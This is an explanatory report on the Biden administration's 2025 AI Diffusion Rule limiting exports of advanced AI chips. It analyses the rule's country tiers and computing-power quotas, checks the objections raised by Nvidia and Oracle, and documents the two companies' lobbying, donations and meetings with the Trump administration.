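# Nvidia and Oracle's Campaign Against the Biden AI Diffusion Rule

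## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, was a United States regulation on the export of advanced computer chips. The Biden administration released it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have required a licence to sell anywhere in the world the chips most used for training and running AI models. It would have waived that requirement or capped sales depending on where the buyer was headquartered, how much computing power it wanted and how well it guarded its data centres. Nvidia, the main seller of such chips, and Oracle, a software company with a growing business renting out computing power, led the public opposition. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

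### The controls it built on

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls at the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for shipping the most powerful AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The 2022 control was based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS restricted those versions too, using a new test based on computing power. It also extended the licence requirement to about forty other countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated.

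That left gaps. A buyer in Malaysia or Singapore still needed no licence and could resell chips to a buyer in China, a practice known as diversion. A Chinese company could also rent chips in somebody else's data centre, because using a chip over the internet does not count as exporting it. And US officials had begun to worry about where the largest AI data centres would be built, since some countries that were not close allies had cheap power and plenty of money. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

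Companies knew of a draft by December 2024. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the final text on 15 January 2025, two days after its release. It was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect when issued and BIS invited public comment afterwards. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a copy of the notice's opening pages, gives 15 May 2025 as both the compliance date and the deadline for comments. Some security requirements for data centres were not due to apply until January 2026.

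### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's operative text, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any destination. The requirement also covered re-exports between foreign countries, transfers within a country, and chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that last provision, the rule would have missed most of the chips it targeted, since factories in Taiwan make nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. The rest of the rule set out how exporters could get a licence and when they didn't need one.

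Buyers in 18 partner countries, informally called Tier 1, did not need a license. Twelve of the countries were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A buyer still had to certify that it would follow the rule's limits on resale and remote use, and its ultimate parent company had to be from a Tier 1 country or the United States. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a commentary from a chip-industry research firm, gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that the rule would have treated as Chinese because its majority owner is Chinese. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, therefore slightly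 overstates the exemption when it says that "no restrictions apply" to sales to these partners.

At the other end, Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists them all. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these destinations, meaning it would refuse a license application unless the applicant could overcome a strong default against approval.

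Every other country was in Tier 2. TrendForce, a market-research firm, names India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as examples. Tier 2 also included European Union members that were not on the list of 18, such as Poland and Portugal. Most of the rule's provisions, and most of the argument about it, concerned this tier.

### Counting the quotas

The rule set its limits in units of computing power instead of numbers of chips. The unit is total processing performance, or TPP:

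TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on

A chip that handles several number formats is rated by its highest score among them. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. BIS evidently used almost the same figure, because each entry in its table of quotas for approved national data-centre operators, discussed below, is a round number of chips multiplied by 15,825. 633,000,000 TPP is 40,000 chips, and 5,064,000,000 is 320,000. Dividing the other limits by 15,825 converts them to H100s.

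| Limit | TPP | ÷ 15,825 = H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| Country allocation, doubled by agreement | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Applicants would have shared a single allocation for each Tier 2 country. Under BIS's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the codified version of the licensing policy, BIS would have presumed in favour of applications for a country until the licences granted since the start of 2025 totalled 790 million TPP. After that, it would have followed a policy of denial. A government that gave Washington assurances about its own controls could have received up to twice that allocation. Applicants would have had to attach a purchase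 order, and licences would generally have lasted only a year, making it hard to reserve part of the allocation for a project that might never happen.

A quota set in TPP covers fewer chips as chips become more powerful. Nvidia's later B200 scores roughly 36,000 TPP, so the same allocation would have covered about 22,000 of them. The country would have had as much computing power as before, but less relative to what the largest builders elsewhere were installing. TrendForce therefore said the caps were likely to tighten in effect over time.

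Small orders needed no licence and did not count against a country's allocation. A single buyer, counted together with its parent company, could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year this way. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders fell below this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Another exception let chips move without a licence for development, manufacturing and storage, so that Nvidia's suppliers in Asia could keep assembling its products.

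### Approved companies

A country could receive more than its allocation of 50,000 chips, because the rule let large data-centre operators obtain chips separately as validated end users. These are companies that BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship to them without applying for a licence each time. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024. The new rule split the status into two kinds, and BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips going to either kind of approved company would not count against the host country's allocation.

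A National Validated End User could have its headquarters anywhere outside Tier 3. It got a separate quota in each country where it won approval, rising from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Under the guidelines, this depended on an arrangement between the host government and the United States.

A Universal Validated End User (UVEU) had to come from the United States or a Tier 1 country. It got one approval for the whole world outside Tier 3, with no fixed quota. Instead the rule limited how it could spread its chips:

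- no more than 25% of its total computing power outside Tier 1 and the United States;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside them;
- for US companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

Under the rule, an American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put the other 500,000 in Tier 1 countries, or up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country. Using the full Tier 2 allowance would therefore have required at least four countries and left 250,000 for Tier 1. The company could not have put any in Tier 3 countries.

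The limits rise slowly as a company's fleet grows. A company that has reached 7% in one country has to add about 14 chips worldwide to put one more there, with the other 13 or so going elsewhere. The White House expected the 7% provision to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips", but a company would need a worldwide fleet of almost 2.9 million to place even 200,000 in a single country.

Approval came with many conditions. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm it every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They had to screen staff for past work with Chinese state bodies, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply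 chains, and send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year. National operators also had to show they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

### Rented chips and model weights

Limits on shipping chips would achieve little if a foreign developer could train the same model on rented ones, so the rule also restricted what approved companies could do with their chips. Without permission from BIS, they could not train the most advanced closed models outside the United States and Tier 1, or rent out computing power for that purpose to customers headquartered outside those countries. Cloud companies in Tier 1 that bought chips licence-free had to accept a similar restriction on renting. Customers everywhere could still use AI models in ordinary ways and do modest retraining of existing ones.

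The rule also put export controls on a model's weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. BIS set the initial threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training and exempted every model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Companies from the United States and Tier 1 could still keep their own weights in Tier 2 data centres that met the security standards. BIS would presume that licence applications from all other companies should be denied.

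### The government's case

In the opening of its notice, the administration justified the rule by citing a warning from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could support cyberattacks, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and assist mass surveillance. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and almost all such chips depend on American technology, so controlling them gave the US government influence over who could build these models and under what security.

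The main argument for making that control global was enforcement. BIS cannot track every chip. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, interpreted the quotas as an admission of this, because less surplus computing power in the world means less can reach China, even when inspectors miss a shipment. The rest would go to companies that had agreed to audits. The administration could also argue that it was offering many buyers better terms than they had. A Saudi company that had needed a licence for every advanced chip since 2023 would be able to place small orders without one, its licence applications would be presumed approved up to a published limit, and it could get much larger volumes if its government cooperated. In return, the White House said, the world's AI would run "on American rails".

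All this depends on the limits applying only where the danger was. The preamble promised to "address only the starkest risks identified at the frontier of AI development", a claim that the chip makers' trade association rejected in SIA (2025), its formal comments on the rule. CSIS describes the aim as keeping Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind a frontier of 10^26 operations. But 50,000 H100s in a single cluster, running at 40% of their peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, so the country allocation alone could not have kept a determined Tier 2 government below that line. It would have worked only if many buyers had split the chips between them, or if the frontier had kept rising while the quota stayed fixed. Approved companies could have assembled far more than 50,000 chips, so the rule relied on the ban on training to restrict them.

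### What Nvidia and Oracle stood to lose

The rule would have limited how many of its best chips Nvidia could sell to a large part of the world. At an assumed price of $30,000 per H100, a Tier 2 country's basic allocation comes to about $1.5 billion of chips over three years, which is a lot for a small economy but very little for a Gulf state planning a national AI industry. Nvidia could still have sold without a cap in the United States and to Tier 1 buyers, and approved companies could have bought well beyond the country allocations, so its losses would have depended on how many customers qualified and how quickly. SemiAnalysis doubted that Western demand would replace the lost sales, because H100 prices were already falling. It also noted that Nvidia earned lower margins on the H20, a weaker chip designed to be legal to sell to China, which came under separate controls.

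Oracle was in a different position because it buys chips and rents out their use. As an American company, it could apply for UVEU status, which would have let it build in most of the world with a single approval. But the rule limited the share of its chips that it could place abroad. A cloud company with 200,000 H100s could put only 14,000 in any one Tier 2 country and 50,000 in all of them together. Such limits most restrict a company whose foreign plans are large relative to what it already owns, as Oracle's were. In October 2024 it had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country. To fill a 100,000-chip site there, it would have needed more than 1.4 million chips worldwide, at least half of them in the United States. It would also have had to turn away customers from outside Tier 1 who wanted to train the most advanced closed models, wherever the data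 centre was.

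## The arguments against the rule and the replies to them

Oracle began its campaign before BIS issued the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, attacked a draft of it on Oracle's website on 19 December 2024 and published two more posts, on 5 January and 4 February 2025. Nvidia responded on 13 January, the day BIS released the rule, with a much shorter statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs.

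The two companies wanted the same outcome but argued for it differently. In his second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Oracle's Glueck accepted that the United States must control the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and the training of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. In the third, *America Last* (2025), he endorsed the ban on shipments to China and the other Tier 3 countries. Citing details from the rule's text, he objected that BIS had regulated nearly all commercial cloud computing to reach a few dangerous uses.

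Finkle made no such concessions in NVIDIA's statement, writing that the new rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". A week before Trump took office again, he credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". He said little about how the rule worked, so most of the arguments that can be checked are Oracle's.

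### Would Chinese suppliers have filled the gap?

Glueck's main prediction was that the rule would hand foreign markets to China, known as backfill. A buyer in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia that couldn't get enough American chips would order Chinese ones, and the revenue would help Chinese companies catch up. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) cited African telecoms as the precedent, a market he said Huawei had won with cheap, subsidised equipment.

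Glueck argued that China could make up for having much weaker chips than Nvidia's by using more of them, because AI work divides into many calculations that can run at the same time. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video games that GPUs once mainly served. The approach works up to a point. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend chips into one system, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and the research group Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. But someone has to manufacture the extra chips. CSIS put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second and Nvidia's best Blackwell chip at 2,250 trillion, so matching 10,000 Blackwells would take about 56,000 to 80,000 of Huawei's chips.

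Mario's Law also implies that the embargo on China is pointless. If a buyer could always make up for weak chips by using more of them, Chinese developers could do so with domestic chips. Yet by February Glueck supported the embargo and credited controls on chip manufacturing with frustrating Beijing's plans. The two positions are consistent only if China cannot make enough chips, and in that case it would have few to export.

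Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes vary a lot. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, collected the public figures in December 2025 and built two scenarios for Huawei's production in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, one in line with the highest public estimates and one assuming twice as much. Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor in an AI chip and which Huawei struggles to obtain.

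| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, as reported by McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | under 3% |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | about 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | under 4% |

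Part of the disagreement comes from whether people count processor dies or finished chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only a fraction of them for lack of memory. Epoch AI's later figure for that year equals McGuire's high scenario, which suggests that Huawei made more chips than most observers had expected. It relied partly on foreign components it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026.

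Epoch AI's 2026 total for Huawei consists of 750,000 chips with slower, more available memory, 430,000 with leftover and smuggled Korean memory, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. Epoch AI converts these to 880,000 H100 equivalents using TPP, the measure used in the rule, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei had exported all of its chips, they would have filled the basic three-year allocations of about 17 of the roughly 143 Tier 2 countries, leaving none for China. Even this probably overstates Huawei's capacity, because its less mature software gets less performance out of each chip.

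Glueck also argued that unmet foreign demand would pay for China's chip industry and relieve Beijing of the need to subsidise it. But Huawei was limited by memory and manufacturing, not by a lack of customers, and more foreign orders would have done little about either limit in the short run. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's manufacturing partner gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese rival, and that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to make, compared with about three for similar chips in Taiwan.

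The evidence of backfill is better inside China, where Nvidia faced separate US controls and a government that wanted buyers to choose domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share there had "dropped to zero", and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. This shows that Chinese firms can take over sales when Nvidia leaves, but also that the home market absorbs most of what they make.

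Exports have been slower to arrive. In December 2025 McGuire knew of no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. By September 2026 Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), though its chips still trailed Nvidia's best.

None of this tests Glueck's prediction directly, because the rule was never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce it. Tier 2 buyers could keep ordering from Nvidia, so weak Chinese exports in 2025 and 2026 don't show what those buyers would have done under a quota. The production figures do make large-scale backfill before 2027 very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about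 the 2030s. CSIS, which rejected the short-term prediction, thought state money might eventually bring Chinese chips close to American ones, and that countries resentful of the quotas might build a modest alternative.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Two weeks later Glueck presented it as proof of Mario's Law, since DeepSeek had reportedly used lower-performance GPUs. But those GPUs were Nvidia H800s, made for China under the 2022 controls. DeepSeek also succeeded mostly by needing less computing power, whereas Mario's Law is about using more chips to get the same computing power. Few developers had tried the Chinese hardware that Glueck expected foreign buyers to turn to. CSIS cites an Epoch AI count in which only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Huawei's chips.

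R1 better supports Glueck's worry that customers abroad would adopt Chinese models running on Chinese cloud services, since DeepSeek had published a strong model that anyone could download. The rule could not stop that, and CSIS thought it might encourage Tier 2 countries to build on Chinese open models. Glueck was unsure how much the episode mattered. In the same post, he called DeepSeek "far more evolutionary than revolutionary" and suspected that the company had not disclosed everything behind its success.

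### Ordinary computing and diverted chips

Most AI chips do routine work. Glueck listed a bank's checks for money laundering, a national health service, personnel software and video games, and said none of these could threaten national security. He described the chips as "on rails", meaning tied to the systems they served. The cloud company owned them and knew where they were, and any site large enough to train a frontier model would use too much electricity to hide.

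The rule left companies free to do everything on Glueck's list. BIS's conditions for approved data-centre companies expressly permit renting out chips to run existing models. BIS limited the number of chips instead, because a cloud company can switch the same hardware from a bank's workload to training a model by changing the software. Glueck's objection is stronger as a complaint about the burden on users, since a quota on chips affects all of them, including the great majority who pose no danger. He proposed regulating only very large installations and their customers, which would have given BIS less control over smaller purchases that a buyer could later combine.

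He also cited a RAND study which found that current language models gave no meaningful advantage to people planning a large biological attack, but did not rule out that later models might. The rule was about those later models, and its threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Finkle went further than Glueck and said that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". The claim has some basis, because the chip controls started at 4,800 TPP and Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, scores about 5,285. But the exception for small orders would have let a single buyer import some 5,000 of those cards a year, so the rule would hardly have affected people who play games.

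On diversion, Glueck's claim was narrower than it sounds. He said that nobody could secretly remove large numbers of GPUs from US cloud providers. The known cases don't contradict him, because they involve other kinds of company:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about the final destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.
- Later that year a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in a US court over a scheme to ship at least $160 million of H100s and similar chips to China and other prohibited destinations.
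- McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.
- Epoch AI concludes that Huawei has also smuggled foreign memory.

The last two concern parts for Chinese chips, and the rule's quotas on finished AI chips would not have stopped them. The first two involve traders and are closer to what BIS feared. An American cloud company has a reputation and a large US business to lose if its chips disappear. A reseller set up last year may have neither, and BIS applied the country quotas mainly to buyers it had not vetted. Glueck's evidence about Oracle and its American competitors supports lighter treatment for them, which the rule partly gave them through UVEU status, but it is of little use in judging other buyers.

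Foreign data-centre firms that rent chips to Chinese customers raise a separate problem. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, some of it in the buildings of DayOne, which used to be part of the Chinese operator GDS. Such leasing isn't diversion and, as McGuire notes, it isn't illegal. The chips can stay where their owner says they are and still train a Chinese model. Glueck's point about knowing where the chips are doesn't answer this problem, but his suggestion that the government should learn who the customers are would partly address it.

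### The country tiers

Glueck called the tiers arbitrary and gave good examples. Yemen was in the same tier as Israel. Switzerland and Poland were among the 20 favoured countries in the draft but not the final 18, and BIS left out India, Brazil and Mexico altogether. French Guiana got the best treatment because it is part of France.

However, countries in the same tier would not all have fared alike. Israel could have given the assurances needed to double its allocation and sought approval for its own data-centre operators, whereas Yemen had little prospect of doing either. CSIS suggests that BIS was choosing countries whose export controls and enforcement resembled America's, which would explain why some firm allies were left off the list. But CSIS inferred this from which countries were on the list, and called it an unofficial filter. A government trying to move up a tier would have wanted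 more definite criteria, and CSIS recommended clear requirements for promotion.

The rule did diplomatic damage, whatever the reasoning behind it. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so", after their support for American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also rejected the common defence that few Tier 2 countries would ever have trained a frontier model anyway, because forbidding a country to try is different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

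### Quotas, percentages and security standards

Glueck used numbers to support several of his claims that the rule was unworkable. He divided the 25% limit for all of Tier 2 by the 7% limit for a single country, got 3.57, and concluded that a company with UVEU status could serve only three and a half of the tier's countries. But 7% was a ceiling, so 3.57 is the number of countries that could receive the maximum. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put about 1,750 in each of 143 countries, or 10,000 in each of 25.

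Glueck also said that most countries would get no American chips through approved companies. The percentages did not require that. Some countries might well have been left out, because companies prefer a few large sites to many small ones, but those countries could still have bought chips directly, through their own allocations and the exception for small orders.

Glueck's claim that the rule "managed to shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80 percent" is harder to explain. He gave no calculation, only a link to a *Wall Street Journal* article. According to CSIS, the United States and Tier 1 countries already had more than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. On that measure, American firms would have lost less than a quarter of the market even if they had lost every sale in the rest of the world, including China, and the rule still allowed substantial sales to Tier 2. Present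 capacity understates what was at stake in fast-growing markets such as Malaysia, where capacity was on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, but even that growth doesn't bring the loss close to 80%. Glueck counted about 143 of some 185 countries in Tier 2, or 77%, so he may have been thinking of a share of countries.

The dispute over FedRAMP High, the security standard for approved data centres, is less one-sided. Glueck said that no data centre abroad complied, because one of the standard's controls requires a location under US jurisdiction. If BIS had insisted on that control, no company could have used UVEU status for a foreign site. The rule required security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, which is looser than full certification, and it neither mentioned nor waived the location control. BIS's published answers added to the uncertainty by referring simply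 to "compliance with FedRAMP High".

BIS probably didn't mean to create a permit for building abroad that was impossible to use there. Glueck's January post also described the location requirement as covering the storage of US government data, which a commercial site in Malaysia would have no reason to hold. He showed that the drafting was unclear and that existing sites would need expensive changes, but not that compliance was impossible. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these conditions, which left BIS time to clarify them.

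His argument against the percentages was stronger. A company that installed more GPUs for games or office software in the United States would have gained the right to place more GPUs in Malaysia, even though nothing about Malaysia had changed. If 70,000 chips in one country are a security risk, they are a risk regardless of who owns them or how many chips the owner has at home. The percentages are a poor measure of that risk, though they make sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States and allied countries, which was one of the administration's stated aims.

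### Issued without consultation

Both companies objected to how BIS made the rule. Finkle wrote that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review". Glueck complained that an interim final rule was final in every way that mattered, and that the administration was rushing it out days before leaving office. He wanted BIS to withdraw it and publish a proposed rule instead, and said there was no AI crisis that "can't wait 90 days".

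The complaint about Congress is weak. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave BIS the power to write such rules and exempted them from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. Companies also had some warning, since Glueck was criticising a draft of about 200 pages almost four weeks before BIS released the rule. BIS then gave them 120 days to prepare, up from 60 in the draft. In the notice reproduced by FR Tracker, the bureau said the delay would let companies study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply.

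But the timetable undercut that promise. Comments were due the day compliance began, so a company that used the whole comment period could not have expected BIS to change the rule before it had to comply. BIS held its public briefing on 15 January, after the text was settled. By the time it had received all 67 comments, it had already announced the rescission.

The 120-day delay gave buyers time to stock up, so preventing stockpiling, which is sometimes a good reason for an agency to act before consulting, hardly applied here. Consultation might also have settled the questions about FedRAMP High and the choice of countries before they became arguments for scrapping the whole rule. Even Hoefer, who argued in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (2025) that the rule had attempted "a careful balance", wanted universities, start-ups and allied governments to be involved in any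 revision, as well as security officials.

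## Lobbying, money, allies and opponents

Besides submitting public comments, companies could reach the officials who would decide the rule's future by sending lobbyists, donating money, meeting the president or finding allies to write letters. Federal law requires companies to disclose only some of this activity.

### What a lobbying report contains

A company with its own registered lobbyists must file a lobbying disclosure report with Congress every quarter. The report gives a good-faith estimate of the company's total lobbying costs, rounded to the nearest $10,000. For each broad issue area, it lists the bills and regulations the company lobbied on, the parts of government it contacted and the lobbyists involved. The company doesn't have to say which officials it met, when, or what it wanted. It also doesn't have to divide the total between issues, so nobody can calculate from these reports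 what Nvidia or Oracle spent against the AI Diffusion Rule.

The totals are not strictly comparable either, because a company may count its costs by the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act or by those in the tax code. The tax definitions leave out contact with most executive-branch officials outside the White House and below the top of a department. NVIDIA (2026) used them in its report for the first quarter of 2026, while the AI developer Anthropic (2026) used the act's. If Nvidia counted the same way a year earlier, its total may have excluded time spent with the BIS staff who write export controls. By contrast, Glueck told stockholders in Oracle's *2024 Political Activity Report* (2025) that the company tries to be "over-inclusive" when it adds up its lobbying costs.

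### The filings

Nvidia used to lobby through outside firms. ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation* lists some of the people those firms assigned to Nvidia, including two former aides to Senator Amy Klobuchar. Nvidia's registration of in-house lobbyists took effect on 31 March 2025. Its first-quarter report, Finkle's *Lobbying Report* (2025), refers to BIS's "Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636". The number is the last five digits of the AI Diffusion Rule's Federal Register document number.

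The two lobbyists named in the report are Finkle, who signed it on 25 April, and Stewart Barber, who worked in the US trade representative's office and then the White House during Trump's first term. On trade, they lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office. That list covers all of Nvidia's trade lobbying, including on other export controls, so some of these offices may have heard little about this rule.

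Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying in the quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, a financial-data site. The sum covers five issue areas, including energy, defence and the workforce.

Oracle spent $2.07 million on its own lobbyists in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.52 million in the second, according to data sites that compile the filings. Its second-quarter filing, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), names the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" and lists Glueck among the seven lobbyists for that issue area. The filing covers 15 issue areas, including veterans' health records, corporate tax and the law that forced the sale of TikTok's American business, in which Oracle later took a stake.

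The timing is also unclear, because the Trump administration announced the rescission on 13 May, near the middle of the second quarter. Oracle's lobbyists may have been pressing for repeal in April, discussing a replacement in June, or both. By the last quarter of the year, Pitcock's *Lobbying Report* (2026), also for Oracle, no longer mentioned the Framework but listed newer bills on chip exports. These included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers first, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export controls to rented computing power. Oracle spent $2.32 million on lobbying that quarter, according to the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026).

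### How much the spending changed

Oracle already had a large lobbying operation, which could take on the rule with little change in spending. Legis1's *Oracle Spends $2.1M In-House* reports that the company spent $2.1 million on its own lobbyists in the last quarter of 2024, down 26.8% from the quarter before, when it would have spent about $2.9 million. It spent no more in early 2025, when Glueck published two of his three posts. Spending rose in the second quarter but stayed below the level of the previous summer. In late 2024 Oracle also paid nine outside firms $660,000. Including such fees, it has spent more than $11 million every year since 2021, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series of profiles by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

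Nvidia had to build a lobbying operation. It spent $3.46 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025, according to ICCR, an investor coalition that wants the company to disclose more. Quiver Quantitative reports another $1.46 million for the fourth quarter, bringing the year's total to $4.92 million. Estimates of the increase over 2024 range from about sevenfold to eightfold, the higher figure coming from Raw Story, which would put the 2024 total between $600,000 and $700,000. Legis1 gives a lower baseline of $350,000 a year.

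The change in registration may explain part of the jump. Finkle was already on Nvidia's staff in January 2025, but an outside firm's report covers only the fees it receives. Once Nvidia registered its own lobbyists, it began reporting their cost too.

Most of the increase also came too late to affect the repeal. Nvidia spent just over $1.7 million in the first half of the year, according to Legis1, so about two-thirds of its annual spending came after June. Legis1 also reports that Nvidia's in-house team grew to five, including people who had lobbied for Intel and the chip makers' trade association. Nvidia hired BGR Government Affairs, a well-connected Washington firm, and U.S. Senate records show that an outside firm's registration to lobby for Nvidia took effect on 14 August. By then Nvidia had other concerns, including the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters verify where their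 chips are.

Even after this growth, Nvidia spent much less than the biggest technology companies. The figures below for Meta, Amazon and Alphabet come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the OpenAI figure comes from Raw Story.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million |
| Alphabet | $13.1 million |
| Oracle | more than $11 million |
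| Nvidia | $4.9 million |
| OpenAI | just under $3 million |

### Meetings and donations

Lobbying totals are a poor measure of what a chief executive can do in person. Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, and they discussed chips and AI policy. In April Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States over four years, which fitted the president's wish to bring manufacturing home. On 30 April, about two weeks before the compliance date, Huang told reporters in Washington that any new version of the rule had to recognise how much the world had changed since Biden's version. He wanted the government to help American AI technology spread faster. By then he was talking as if the administration had already decided to rewrite the rule.

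The best-known lobbying episode concerned sales to China and probably has little to do with the rule. In April NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. Within days Nvidia learned that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China after all. The Revolving Door Project (2026) states that Huang paid the $1 million, but the price of a seat doesn't show whether he or anyone else paid for his.

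Nvidia's donation to Trump's inauguration is better documented. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists $1 million from Nvidia, received on 13 January 2025, the day of the rule's release and Finkle's statement. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the committee also received $1 million from the brewer Anheuser-Busch that day, and Amazon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had each given $1 million in December.

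Allison reported for Bloomberg, in *Donald Trump raised record $239 million for his second inauguration*, that more than 140 donors gave at least $1 million. Allison also noted that the H20 decision was about to cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, so Nvidia's gift had not protected its business in China. The inaugural committee's filing lists no donation from Oracle itself.

Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, gave far more, about $45 million, to a nonprofit supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Lake (2026) in *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group*. The law did not require disclosure, and nobody reported the gift until June 2026. Before the gift was reported, Levinthal (2025) wrote in *Oracle invested millions in government influence before winning a major stake* that Ellison had a strong connection with Trump but was not a megadonor.

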